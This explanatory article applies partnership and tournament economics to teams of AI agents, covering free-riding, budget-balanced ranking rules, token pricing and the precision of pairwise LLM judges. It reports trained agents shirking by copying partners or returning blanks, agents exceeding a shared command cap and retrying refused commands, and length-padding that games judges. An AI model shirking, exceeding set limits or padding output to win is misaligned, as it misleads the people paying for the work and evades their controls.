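# Ranking-based incentives for teams of AI agents whose output cannot be scored

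## The problem: work that can be compared but not measured

Ranking-based incentives reward the members of a team according to whose work is better, without measuring how good the work is. Economists developed the theory for human partnerships, such as law firms, and for tournaments, in which workers compete for a prize or a promotion. The theory is now relevant to artificial intelligence because companies assign a single task to several AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan, use tools and act over many steps. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a research system in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to subagents that work in parallel.

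Suppose a company commissions a report on Japan's elderly consumers from two such agents. One forecasts total spending up to 2050 and tests how much the forecast depends on its assumptions. The other divides the elderly by age, income and living arrangements and asks what each group will buy. A reader deciding which shops to open may well find the second part more useful, and can explain why, but has little basis for valuing either part in dollars or scoring it out of a hundred. The example is adapted from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, where the two analyses belong to rival reports. *CompareDR* argues that scoring each analysis separately does not settle which contributes more to the answer.

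People seem to compare more reliably than they score. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. They then asked 51 lawyers to judge the answers, on some tasks by scoring each one against an expert checklist and on others by picking the better of two. When the judgments were pooled for each task, the lawyers' choices came close to the intended order (an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement), while their scores barely matched it (0.150). The gap was much smaller for single judgments. The better answer came out ahead in 66.9% of comparisons and, on scores, in 54.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per scoring.

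The legal result should be discounted somewhat because the better answers were usually also longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. The checklists may also have been poorly suited to the purpose, since answers of different quality tied on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Still, the pattern also appears outside law. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed with one another more when comparing paintings than when scoring them, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and aspect.

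Language models acting as judges show a similar but less consistent pattern. Wu and colleagues had an AI system rewrite reports to make them better, worse or equally good, and human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. A judging model recognised 32 of 40 improvements when it used scores and comparisons together, but only 6 when it scored each report separately on the same criteria. Yet on 80 pairs of reports where human readers had stated a preference, scores alone matched the readers 77.5% of the time and comparisons alone 82.5%, a difference of four pairs. Whether work can be scored is therefore a matter of degree. The theory takes the extreme case, in which the principal knows nothing about the agents' work except who did better.

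### The terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation that commissions the work and sets the reward rule. The principal can also be a program. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), it is a supervisor agent that assigns subtasks and assembles the answers, often without all the information its subordinates have.

*Effort* is anything an agent does that improves the result but uses up time or other resources, such as computing longer, testing code or checking a claim. Malenfant (2026) points out in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* that checking uses computation and time and often benefits some other agent. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies the same model to a lawyer serving a client and a chief executive serving a board. In each case the principal (the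 client or the board) sees the result, which may also depend on luck, but not the effort.

*Efficient effort*, which economists also call first-best, is the level at which one more unit of effort adds exactly as much to the team's output as it costs. With less effort the team misses out on gains, and with more, the last unit costs more than it adds.

A *ranking* orders agents by whose work is better, without measuring how good the work is or how much better. It can be wrong, since the theory requires only that an agent improves its chance of coming first by putting in more effort.

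Two restrictions on payments recur throughout. Under *budget balance*, the payments to the agents always add up to exactly the amount available to divide. Under *limited liability*, no agent can be made to pay in, so the lowest possible reward is zero.

### Free-riding in a team of two

Let two agents put in efforts e1 and e2 and produce an output worth a(e1 + e2), where a is the value that one unit of effort adds. Effort e costs the agent who makes it e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, in *Efficient Tournaments within Teams*, use this example to introduce their theory of ranking within partnerships, and it is simple enough to work by hand. The team's surplus is its output less both costs:

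surplus = a(e1 + e2) − e1²/2 − e2²/2

One more unit of effort from either agent adds a to output and costs e, so the efficient effort for each is e = a. Output is then 2a², each agent's effort costs a²/2, and the surplus is a².

If the agents split the output equally, agent 1's payoff is a(e1 + e2)/2 minus e1²/2 for its effort. A further unit of effort brings it only a/2, because the other half of the gain goes to its partner, so it stops at e1 = a/2. Agent 2 does the same. Output drops to a² and the deduction for effort drops to a²/8 per agent, leaving a surplus of 0.75a², a quarter less than the team could have had.

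An example with a = 10 shows why good intentions are not enough to sustain the efficient outcome. If both agents put in 10, each receives 100 and bears a cost of 50, for a net gain of 50. If one agent cuts its effort to 5 while its partner stays at 10, it receives 75, bears a cost of 12.5 and nets 62.5, while the partner nets 25. If both cut, each nets 37.5. Each agent therefore nets more by cutting, whatever its partner does, but when both cut, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is *free-riding*, in which an agent does too little because it bears the whole cost of its effort and gets only part of the benefit.

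Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. An agent with a fixed share s chooses effort sa, so raising one agent's share increases its effort but reduces the other's. The surplus is a²[1 − (s₁² + s₂²)/2], where s₁ and s₂ are the two agents' shares, and it is largest when the shares are equal. If one agent gets everything, the other does no work and the surplus is only 0.5a².

Larger teams lose far more. When n agents receive equal shares, each puts in effort a/n, so their total effort is a regardless of team size. Ten agents therefore produce exactly as much as one agent who works alone and keeps everything, with the effort split among them.

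| Agents | Effort of each | Surplus on equal shares | Attainable surplus | Share attained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.5a² | 0.5a² | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5a | 0.75a² | a² | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2a | 0.9a² | 2.5a² | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1a | 0.95a² | 5a² | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01a | 0.995a² | 50a² | 2% |

The exact percentages depend on this example's assumptions that the agents' efforts simply add up and that every unit is worth the same, but the direction of the effect does not.

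Behaviour that looks like free-riding has already appeared in teams of AI agents. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents, one to plan and one to carry out the reasoning, trained with a single shared reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised the planner's messages, or returned blanks, and the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This may not be free-riding in the economists' sense. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the laziness to a term in the training formula that favours exchanges with fewer turns, although removing the term did not fully solve the problem. The two agents also ran on the same underlying model, with different instructions, so it is hard to say that either had any effort of its own to save.

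### Holmström's theorem

Instead of fixed shares, the principal could pay bonuses above a target, give the first thousand dollars to one agent and the rest to the other, or fine everyone when output is too low. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) proved that no rule works if it depends only on total output and balances the budget.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills in the proof, states the theorem's conditions. There are at least two agents. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, at a rate that never increases, and each agent's cost rises smoothly with its effort, at a rate that never falls. Agents care only about money and effort, and they are risk-neutral, meaning they value every additional dollar equally. The efficient outcome requires some effort from everyone and leaves a positive surplus. Output depends on the agents' efforts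 without random error, and no one else can observe an agent's effort. Payments may be negative, so the theorem also covers fines. Under these conditions, no balanced rule makes efficient effort a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by departing alone.

At the efficient level of effort, one more unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs the agent. An agent will therefore choose that level only if its pay rises by a dollar for each dollar it adds to output. If this holds for all n agents, their total pay rises by n dollars for every dollar of output. But under budget balance total pay rises by only one dollar, so a team of two or more agents cannot meet both conditions.

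Border labels this a fake proof because it assumes pay is a smooth function of output, so it does not cover rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof does cover them, as the example with a = 10 shows. Suppose output is 199 instead of the efficient 200. Either agent could have caused the shortfall by reducing its effort from 10 to 9.9, which would have saved it 0.995 in costs, and nobody knows which one did. To deter both, the rule must cut each agent's pay by at least 0.995 when output is 199, or 1.99 in total. But output fell by only 1, and with a balanced budget total pay cannot fall by more than output does, so even a rule with jumps cannot deter both agents.

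Relaxing any one of these conditions could solve the problem, and the best-known approach is to give up budget balance. In the example, a rule that pays each agent 100 if output reaches 200, and nothing otherwise, makes efficient effort an equilibrium, because an agent that reduces its effort loses 100 and saves at most 50. But as Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, if output is 199, the team is supposed to throw all of it away, and every member would rather cancel the agreement and share the money. Enforcing the rule therefore requires an outsider with a claim on the forfeited output, which Holmström saw as a reason for firms to have owners who do not do the work.

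Rasmusen found another solution, which depends on the agents' attitude to risk. If output falls short, the rule fines one agent chosen at random and gives the money to the others, or fines everyone except one. The money stays within the team, and agents who dislike risk enough, or who have enough to lose, will work to avoid the lottery. The lottery gives risk-neutral agents no extra reason to work, because they care only about their average pay, and it doesn't lower that average any further than the fall in output already does.

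Gershkov and colleagues collect further exceptions from the literature. Efficiency is possible in some teams where agents choose among a few fixed levels of effort, and in some where the weakest contribution alone determines the output. In the second kind of team, more effort from one agent is useless without more from the others, so efficiency requires the agents' marginal costs to add up to the value of one more unit of output. Shares that add up to one can meet this condition. A balanced rule can also work when agents act in sequence and each sees what its predecessors did, or when one agent can observe and report on another. Some of these exceptions may apply to AI teams, particularly pipelines in which each agent receives the last one's work. The theorem still applies to a group working in parallel on one report, with many gradations of effort and nobody observing the agents.

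### What a ranking adds

The proof depends on the principal not knowing which agent is responsible when output falls short. In the example, an output of 150 could come from efforts of 10 and 5 or from efforts of 5 and 10, and measuring the total more precisely would not distinguish the two cases. A ranking can distinguish them, because even an unreliable judge will put agent 1 first more often in the first case than in the second.

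Under what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the principal's existing signals provide. In his example of burglary insurance, if precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thieves take, the insurer should charge the customer a deductible for the break-in and ignore the size of the loss, which carries no information about the precautions. By the same test, a second, equally exact count of the team's output would be worthless to the principal, while a ranking that responds to effort would be valuable even if it is often wrong.

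Ranking helps with a balanced budget because it changes who receives the gain from extra effort. Under equal shares, an extra unit of effort by agent 1 adds *a* to the output, and agent 2 receives half of that without doing any more work. If pay also depends on the ranking, the same unit makes agent 2 less likely to come first, which moves some expected pay from agent 2 back to agent 1. When the gap between the winner's and the loser's share is right, this loss cancels agent 2's gain, so agent 1 receives the full value of its extra effort. The same holds for agent 2's effort, and the payments still add up to the output.

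Rasmusen remarked early on that if the principal observes individual efforts with some error, a balanced budget can sometimes be efficient even for risk-neutral agents. He suggested giving the whole output to the agent whose observed effort is closest to the efficient level. That scheme requires at least a rough measurement of each agent's effort and a known efficient level to compare it with. Gershkov and colleagues require only a noisy report of who came first, on which the agents can base an enforceable contract.

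"Competition per se is worthless," Holmström wrote of competition between agents in the 1982 paper. He saw merit in comparing agents only as a way to extract information, for instance when a common shock such as a recession affects everybody's results and the comparison filters it out. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Holmström was writing about a principal who may break the budget and can therefore deal with free-riding by other means. Without that freedom, the comparison must also supply the incentive that sharing removes. It still has to carry information to do this, since a coin toss would also produce a winner and a loser but would leave effort exactly where equal shares left it.

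This theory assumes a ranking of effort, but a reader of the report on Japan ranks the work. The theory still works if more effort reliably makes a contribution look better to the reader. It works badly if something that takes little effort has the same effect. Length may be one example, since the lawyers seemed to prefer longer answers and an agent can write a longer answer without having checked anything.

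### Scoring output and dividing it

Free-riding arose in the example because the agents had to share the output and the total did not reveal who had contributed what. This happened even though everyone knew the total to the last dollar. Output that cannot be scored is easy to confuse with output that cannot be divided into individual contributions, but a principal has different options in each case.

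A company can divide the proceeds of a team's work even if no judge can put a number on the work's quality, as long as the proceeds can be counted and split. If the company sells the report on Japan to subscribers, it receives revenue whether or not anyone could have graded the two analyses beforehand. It can then use a rule such as "60% to the agent ranked first, 40% to the other" to calculate exactly what to pay each agent. The company can set these percentages before it has any idea what the report will earn. A bonus for reaching a target requires more information, since somebody has to know what the team would have produced at efficient effort.

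Human organisations have long divided rewards for work they could not grade. Gershkov and colleagues mention the British navy's prize rules under an act of 1708. When a warship captured an enemy vessel, three eighths of the proceeds went to the captain, one eighth to each of three groups of officers, and two eighths to the crew. The sale of the ship set the amount to be shared, so no one had to value the seamanship. Gershkov and colleagues also cite Goldman Sachs, which set aside 20.2 billion dollars for salaries and bonuses in 2007, roughly half its net revenue. In both cases the size of the pool depended on what the group had achieved together. The navy based each man's share on his station on board, and fixed shares like these invite free-riding. A bank that awards bonuses on relative performance is closer to the contract they have in mind.

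The reverse case, a score with no revenue to share, is common in software. An agent's code for an internal tool may pass 47 of 50 tests, but the tool earns the company no money to share with the agents. Plenty of work produces neither a score nor revenue, such as a memo that helps a manager decide against a merger or a safety review that finds no fault. A judge may still be able to say which agent did more for the memo, but there is no revenue to split. The principal then has to fund the reward itself, and extra effort by the agents no longer increases the amount they divide.

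## Deciding who bears the cost and who receives the reward

A law firm partner who works late gives up free time and collects a share of the profits, so the same person bears the cost of effort and receives the reward. An AI agent gives up no free time and has no bank account. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an agent's objectives so that it never shirks. They add that an agent responsible for its own debts would need assets in its own name, which would require new legal rules. "Paying an AI agent" therefore has to mean something else, and there are three possible meanings.

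| Form of payment | Who bears the cost of effort | What the reward is | Who maximises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the firm that runs the agent | The firm, unless the client pays for computing | Money | The firm, as far as any business maximises profit |
| Telling the agent about a payoff in its instructions | Whoever pays for computing | A description in words | Possibly nobody |
| Using the payoff to train the model | The developer | A number that steers changes to the model | The training algorithm, and perhaps the trained model |

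Partnership theory assumes someone who bears the cost, receives the money and tries to maximise the difference between the two. A firm can meet all three conditions. If the payoff is instead written into a model's instructions, its effect depends on how the model reacts to text, which is an empirical question. The effect of a payoff used in training is a question for the theory of learning algorithms.

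### Paying the firm

Even when a firm is involved, the way it charges determines who bears the cost. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) compares the usual pricing models. Under per-token pricing, the client pays for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The provider earns more from a wordier agent, so the risk is too much effort rather than too little. Under a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost and earns nothing extra for a better answer, so it has a reason to skimp on effort. Under outcome-based pricing, such as a fee for each successful hire, the provider bears the cost and receives part of the benefit, as in the partnership example.

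Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen go further and model the agent itself as maximising money, though they concede that this partly conflates agents with their providers. Their evidence fits the providers better. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks, its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now set the length of its own thinking, and a new effort setting defaulted to medium. Anthropic, rather than the agent, made these changes, both of which saved computing.

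A firm that runs every agent on a team and receives the whole output has nobody to free-ride on. Suppose one firm runs both agents in the earlier example, with a = 10. With efforts of 10 each, it collects 200 and spends 100. If it cuts one agent's effort to 5, it collects 150 and spends 62.5, so its net gain falls from 100 to 87.5. A ranking would only move money between the firm's own accounts. Ranking-based pay is therefore worth considering when the agents belong to different firms, or to divisions with separate budgets.

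### What the firm can hide

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a firm that makes two choices its client cannot see: which language model to run and how many tokens to spend. The client observes the quality of the answer, q, and gives the firm a share α of its value. The firm picks a model m and a number of tokens x to maximise

α q_m(x) − c_m x

where c_m is the cost of a token on model m, in the same units as quality. Extra tokens improve the answer at a diminishing rate:

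q_m(x) = M_m(1 − e^(−k_m x))

Here M_m is the highest quality the model can reach, and k_m is how quickly it approaches that maximum. The first token adds about M_m k_m to quality, so the firm buys no tokens unless its share α exceeds τ_m = c_m/(M_m k_m). Above that level it buys ln(α/τ_m)/k_m tokens. The efficient number of tokens is what the firm would buy at α = 1, when it keeps the full value they add.

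The firm chooses between a cheap model and a stronger, costlier one by comparing its profit from each. With the best number of tokens, its profit from model m is M_m[α − τ_m − τ_m ln(α/τ_m)]. Typically, the cheap model is more profitable when the firm's share α is low, and the stronger one is more profitable above a *switching threshold*. This threshold is below 1 only if the stronger model is the efficient choice.

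Sreenivas and Larson estimated thresholds for pairs of small models on mathematics problems, allowing for the tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. For a pair of Llama models with one and three billion parameters, they set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller's and predicted a switch at a share of 0.367. A learning algorithm that started without the estimates and tried different models and token budgets over 2,000 rounds switched at 0.409.

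A threshold like this would make free-riding increase in jumps. Suppose firms with these two models split the value of a joint result equally, and that value is the sum of their contributions. Two firms would each receive half of the value they add, and both would run the larger model. If a third firm joined, each would receive a third, and all three would switch to the smaller model.

The client also has an interest of its own, because it keeps the remaining 1 − α. For any given model, it does best by offering √τ, and the firm then spends exactly half the efficient number of tokens. The fraction of the surplus that this loses, compared with the efficient benchmark, is

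√τ · h(√τ) / h(τ), where h(z) = 1 − z + z ln z

When τ = 0.04, for example, the client offers the firm 20% of the value. The answer then reaches 80% of the model's ceiling instead of 96%, but the surplus is only 11.5% below the efficient level because the last tokens add little. If 20% is below the switching threshold, the client must also choose between paying more for the stronger model and settling for the weaker one. The client could restore efficiency by charging the firm an upfront fee and letting it keep the entire value, but limited liability rules out the fee.

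This contract needs a number for quality, which Sreenivas and Larson had because their test questions have known answers. A comparison can sometimes replace that number. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a client wants a firm to use the strongest of three models. The best contract pays 3 cents for a long answer without further checks, and 47 cents for a short answer if it compares well with a reference answer from another model. It left the client 14% better off than a contract based on length alone. But the calculation assumes that each model's usual answer length is fixed, so a firm that could tell a weaker model to pad its answers would still collect the 3 cents.

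### Changing the size of the team instead of the pay

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, lets the principal choose the number of agents as well as their pay. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort:

y = e1 + … + en + ε

The variance of the error ε is G(n)σ², which grows faster than the team does. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b for every unit of y, and effort e costs it ce²/2, so it chooses e = b/c. If a unit of output sells for p, efficient effort is p/c. Ray also assumes that agents dislike uncertain pay, to a degree ρ. Raising b therefore brings more effort but also more risk, for which the principal has to compensate them. For a team of fixed size, the best rate is

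b = p / (1 + ρcG(n)σ²)

so noisier measurement calls for weaker incentives. This changes if the principal can also adjust n. When G(n) is a power function, An^γ, the best rate becomes p(γ − 1)/γ, which depends on neither the noise, the cost of effort nor the dislike of risk. All the adjustment falls on the size of the team.

When γ = 2, the best rate is p/2. If the variance σ² quadruples and the principal keeps the same number of agents, it would cut the rate to p/5 and lose 60% of its profit. If it halves the team instead, it can keep the rate at p/2 and lose only 50%. At that rate, each agent puts in half the efficient effort, both before and after the change.

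The finding that team size varies with the environment while incentives stay constant holds only for identical agents and noise that follows a power function. For other forms of noise, incentives still weaken as measurement gets worse, though less than they would in a team of fixed size. Ray extends the model to an AI supervisor that spends resources to reduce the noise. The workers' rate again stays constant for power functions, while the supervisor's rate varies.

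The result also predates AI agents. *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2008) found that pay for performance in human organisations sometimes does not vary with the environment. The 2025 paper reinterprets the dislike of risk as reflecting the chance that a very low payoff might exhaust an agent's computing budget and shut it down. This applies only to agents that someone has put on such a budget. Without a dislike of risk (ρ = 0), the best rate is p however noisy the measure is, and the principal has no reason to stop adding agents. Ray assumes that agents adjust their effort to rewards but does not test this.

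The model also does not solve the problem of dividing a fixed output. Each agent's pay depends on the whole team's result, so with γ = 2 an extra unit of output raises total pay by np/2, which is more than the unit is worth when the team has more than two agents. The principal recovers the money through the fixed payments, which in this example are −(n − 1)b²/c per agent, so every agent in a team of two or more has to pay in. The model therefore satisfies neither budget balance nor limited liability.

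### Payoffs in instructions and in training

Promising an agent a bonus in its instructions does not transfer any money, and whoever pays for the computing still bears the cost of effort. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a reward can change behaviour only by changing what an agent can do, what it receives or what it believes. A promise in the instructions works only through belief, and Su found no detectable effect from such promises in 240 runs. Allocating more computing to the hardest tasks raised success from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su counts this as an incentive, but it looks more like the principal buying extra effort directly.

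In training, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model. The developer pays for the computing, and effort does not lower the model's reward unless the developer deducts something for it. The formula that favoured shorter exchanges in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had much the same effect as such a deduction.

Rauba and colleagues argue that maximising behaviour is often a more natural assumption for AI agents than for people, because developers train and deploy AI agents to optimise objectives. Hadfield and Koh agree that the agents are optimisers, but they compare a training reward to a contract that cannot cover every contingency, so nobody can be sure what the trained agent optimises. Their caution seems right for contracts that pay agents money, because a model that learned to solve problems by being rewarded for correct answers will not necessarily work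 harder for a share of revenue.

### A shared limit that nobody pays for

A principal that runs the agents itself bears the whole cost of their effort and may want to cap it. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested several ways of doing so on a task from *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate permissions. A Planner reads the full requirements but cannot run code. An Executor runs code but sees only a brief, and a Verifier checks the evidence and gives the verdict. The team shared a limit of 20 commands, and no single agent was responsible for keeping to it.

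| Rule | Runs over the limit | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| Limit without a live count | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Live count shown to the agents | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 for Executor and Verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The agents reacted to the count, cutting the median from 70 commands to 29, but most teams still exceeded the cap. When the software enforced the cap, the agents kept trying, and it refused between 1 and 32 further commands per run. Teams under the enforced cap averaged 0.874 for partial progress, compared with 0.860 for teams without a live count, so the cap did no visible harm.

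Five runs per rule can reveal only large differences. If enforcement and the live count were equally effective, a split of four violations to none would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time. Four violations in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The live count is therefore not a dependable safeguard, but five runs are too few to show how often it fails, or even whether it makes violations rarer, because it did better by only one run. The small sample matters less for the zero violations under enforcement, because the software makes a 21st command impossible. Heng used one model for all the runs, and only one task had this limit.

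Enforcement software also has to count the commands themselves. In an earlier round, Heng's software tracked an internal ledger instead, and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands. None of the rules charged an agent for its commands, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would have worked.

### Finding the real recipient

A principal can identify who an incentive actually reaches in five steps.

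1. Find out who pays when an agent uses more tokens. If the principal pays, it can choose the model and cap the tokens itself, preferably in software.
2. Trace the reward to the person or firm whose account it enters. Agents with the same owner count as one agent, because the owner gains nothing when one outranks another.
3. Find out who chooses the model and the token budget, and whether they can still change either for this task. A provider with one setting for all its customers is unlikely to alter it for one client's bonus.
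4. If the reward reaches no owner, check whether it changes anything besides the text of the instructions. A reward that exists only in the text is a prompt, and one used in training depends on what the algorithm actually scores.
5. Vary the reward, keep the tasks and everything else the same, and see whether the choice of model or the number of tokens changes. Without that control, a run of harder tasks could look like a response to higher pay.

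## Obtaining a ranking and measuring its precision

Once the principal knows whom it is paying, it needs someone to judge whose work is better. Human firms often ask an employee's colleagues. Gershkov et al. mention 360-degree assessment, in which subordinates, peers and superiors fill in questionnaires about an employee, and the firm uses their answers, which may be vague, to decide whom to promote. For AI agents, the usual method is *pairwise comparison*, in which a person or a language model reads two pieces of work side by side and picks the better one, which is enough to rank a team of two.

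Larger teams need more verdicts, because 5 agents form 10 pairs and 20 agents form 190. The principal can save money by comparing only some pairs and estimating the rest with the Bradley-Terry model, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. The model gives every agent a positive strength π and sets

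P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Agent i's odds of beating j are therefore π_i to π_j, and multiplying A's odds of beating B by B's odds of beating C gives A's odds of beating C. If A beats B four times in five (odds of 4) and B beats C three times in five (odds of 1.5), the model gives A odds of 6, or an 86% chance, of beating C, even if nobody has compared the two. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts.

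Counting wins works about as well as fitting a Bradley-Terry model when the judge sees every pair. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. For every judge, the ranking by wins matched human ratings of coherence exactly as closely as the Bradley-Terry ranking did. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews evidence that Bradley-Terry does slightly better when the judge sees only some of the pairs.

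Judges can also contradict themselves by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In Gupta and Kumar's coherence test, such cycles occurred in 0.8% to 4.1% of all groups of three summaries, whereas a judge choosing at random would produce them in a quarter of groups. Each article had eight summaries, which form 56 groups of three, so even these low rates left between 33% and 67% of the articles with at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) found cycles in about 1% of groups when language models compared how permissive software licences are.

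*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more contradictions when the compared systems were close in quality and when the judge was weaker. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same, because verdicts between systems of nearly equal quality are close to random. Cycles are therefore mostly caused by an imprecise judge, and they cannot occur in a team of two.

### One formula, two fields

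Economists who study contests use the same formula. In the model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, agents with efforts e1 and e2 compete for a prize, and

P(1 beats 2) = e1^r / (e1^r + e2^r)

Setting each agent's strength π to e^r turns the Bradley-Terry formula into Tullock's. The exponent r is the ranking precision. At r = 0 the ranking is random, at r = 1 an agent that does two thirds of the work wins two thirds of the time, and at very high r the agent that does more almost always wins.

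Both formulas satisfy Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative chances of two options do not depend on what else is available. Hamilton and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry from the axiom, and Jia's *On a class of contest success functions* (2010) analyses the contest formulas that satisfy it. Tullock's formula can also be derived from random error. Suppose the judge perceives the logarithm of each agent's effort plus an error, and picks the agent with the larger sum. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that this gives Tullock's formula if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Here r is 1 divided by the scale of the error, so doubling the typical error halves r.

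The principal cannot find r from verdicts alone. If A beats B 80% of the time, the judge may be precise and the difference in effort small, or the judge imprecise and the difference large. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate precision for each of eight judging models from the models' comparisons. This method shows how precise the models are relative to one another, and those with higher estimates tended to agree more with human ratings (a correlation of 0.72). With a single judge, the precision cannot be separated from the strengths of the items compared. To find r in terms of effort, the principal has to know how much effort the agents made.

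### Measuring r with known efforts

This is easier with AI agents than with people, because the principal can set an agent's effort directly. Taking logarithms of Tullock's formula gives

r = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln(e1 / e2)

where p is the share of comparisons that the higher effort e1 wins. The calibration has four steps.

1. Choose a measure of effort that the principal controls, such as the token budget, and a set of tasks that resemble the real work.
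2. Run the same agent on every task at two levels of effort, one double the other and both near the level that the contract should bring about. Hold both versions to the same length.
3. Hide the effort levels from the judge and put the higher-effort version first in half of the comparisons. Use the same judge, instructions and number of votes as the contract will use.
4. Count how often the higher effort wins, and compute r.

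If an agent that puts in twice its rival's effort wins 80% of the time, r = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. If it wins 60% of the time, r = ln 1.5 / ln 2 = 0.585. The lower r is, the more the winner's share has to exceed the loser's for the contract to work.

A usable estimate of r takes many comparisons. With a 60% win rate at double effort, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0 to 1.2 after 100 comparisons and from 0.3 to 0.9 after 400. Testing a second effort ratio is also useful as a check on the formula. If the odds of winning are 1.5 at double effort, the formula implies odds of 2.25, or a win rate of 69%, at four times the effort. If the actual rate is much lower, extra tokens may have stopped improving the work, and changing the judge won't fix that.

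The limit on length matters because an agent that runs longer may also write more. Suppose the double-effort report beats the ordinary report at odds of 4, but a copy of the ordinary report padded to the same length as the double-effort report beats the original at odds of 2. Length then accounts for half of the log-odds, so r is 1 instead of 2.

### Repeated judgments

The principal can raise r by asking more than once. If each judgment puts the higher-effort agent first 60% of the time and the judgments are independent, a majority of five does so with probability

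10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

At double effort, this raises r from 0.585 to about 1.1. Eleven independent judgments together would be right 75% of the time, giving an r of 1.6.

Judgments are seldom independent, though. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe shared errors with a beta-binomial model. Each pair of answers has its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and parameters p(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1). The correlation ρ is 0 if every pair is equally hard for the judge. It is 1 if the judge always gets some pairs right and always gets the others wrong, in which case further votes only repeat the first. Applied to the example, the model gives these results:

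| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Majority of five is right | r at double effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 1.104 |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 0.650 |
| 0.7 | 60.3% | 0.605 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.585 |

Yang, Hou and Yang found that repeated votes by the same model on a set of deliberately tricky pairs had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for a MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five.

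Yagubyan (2026) does recommend repeated votes in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but the aim there was to recover the model's own majority verdict, which can be wrong. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority, and it took 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary work may flip less often.

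Using different models as judges helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of k judges is commonly measured by its effective number of independent judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size is limited to 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. A test on pairwise preferences gave a similar result of 2.0 effective judges.

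Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A more diverse panel can still be less accurate. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority of a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

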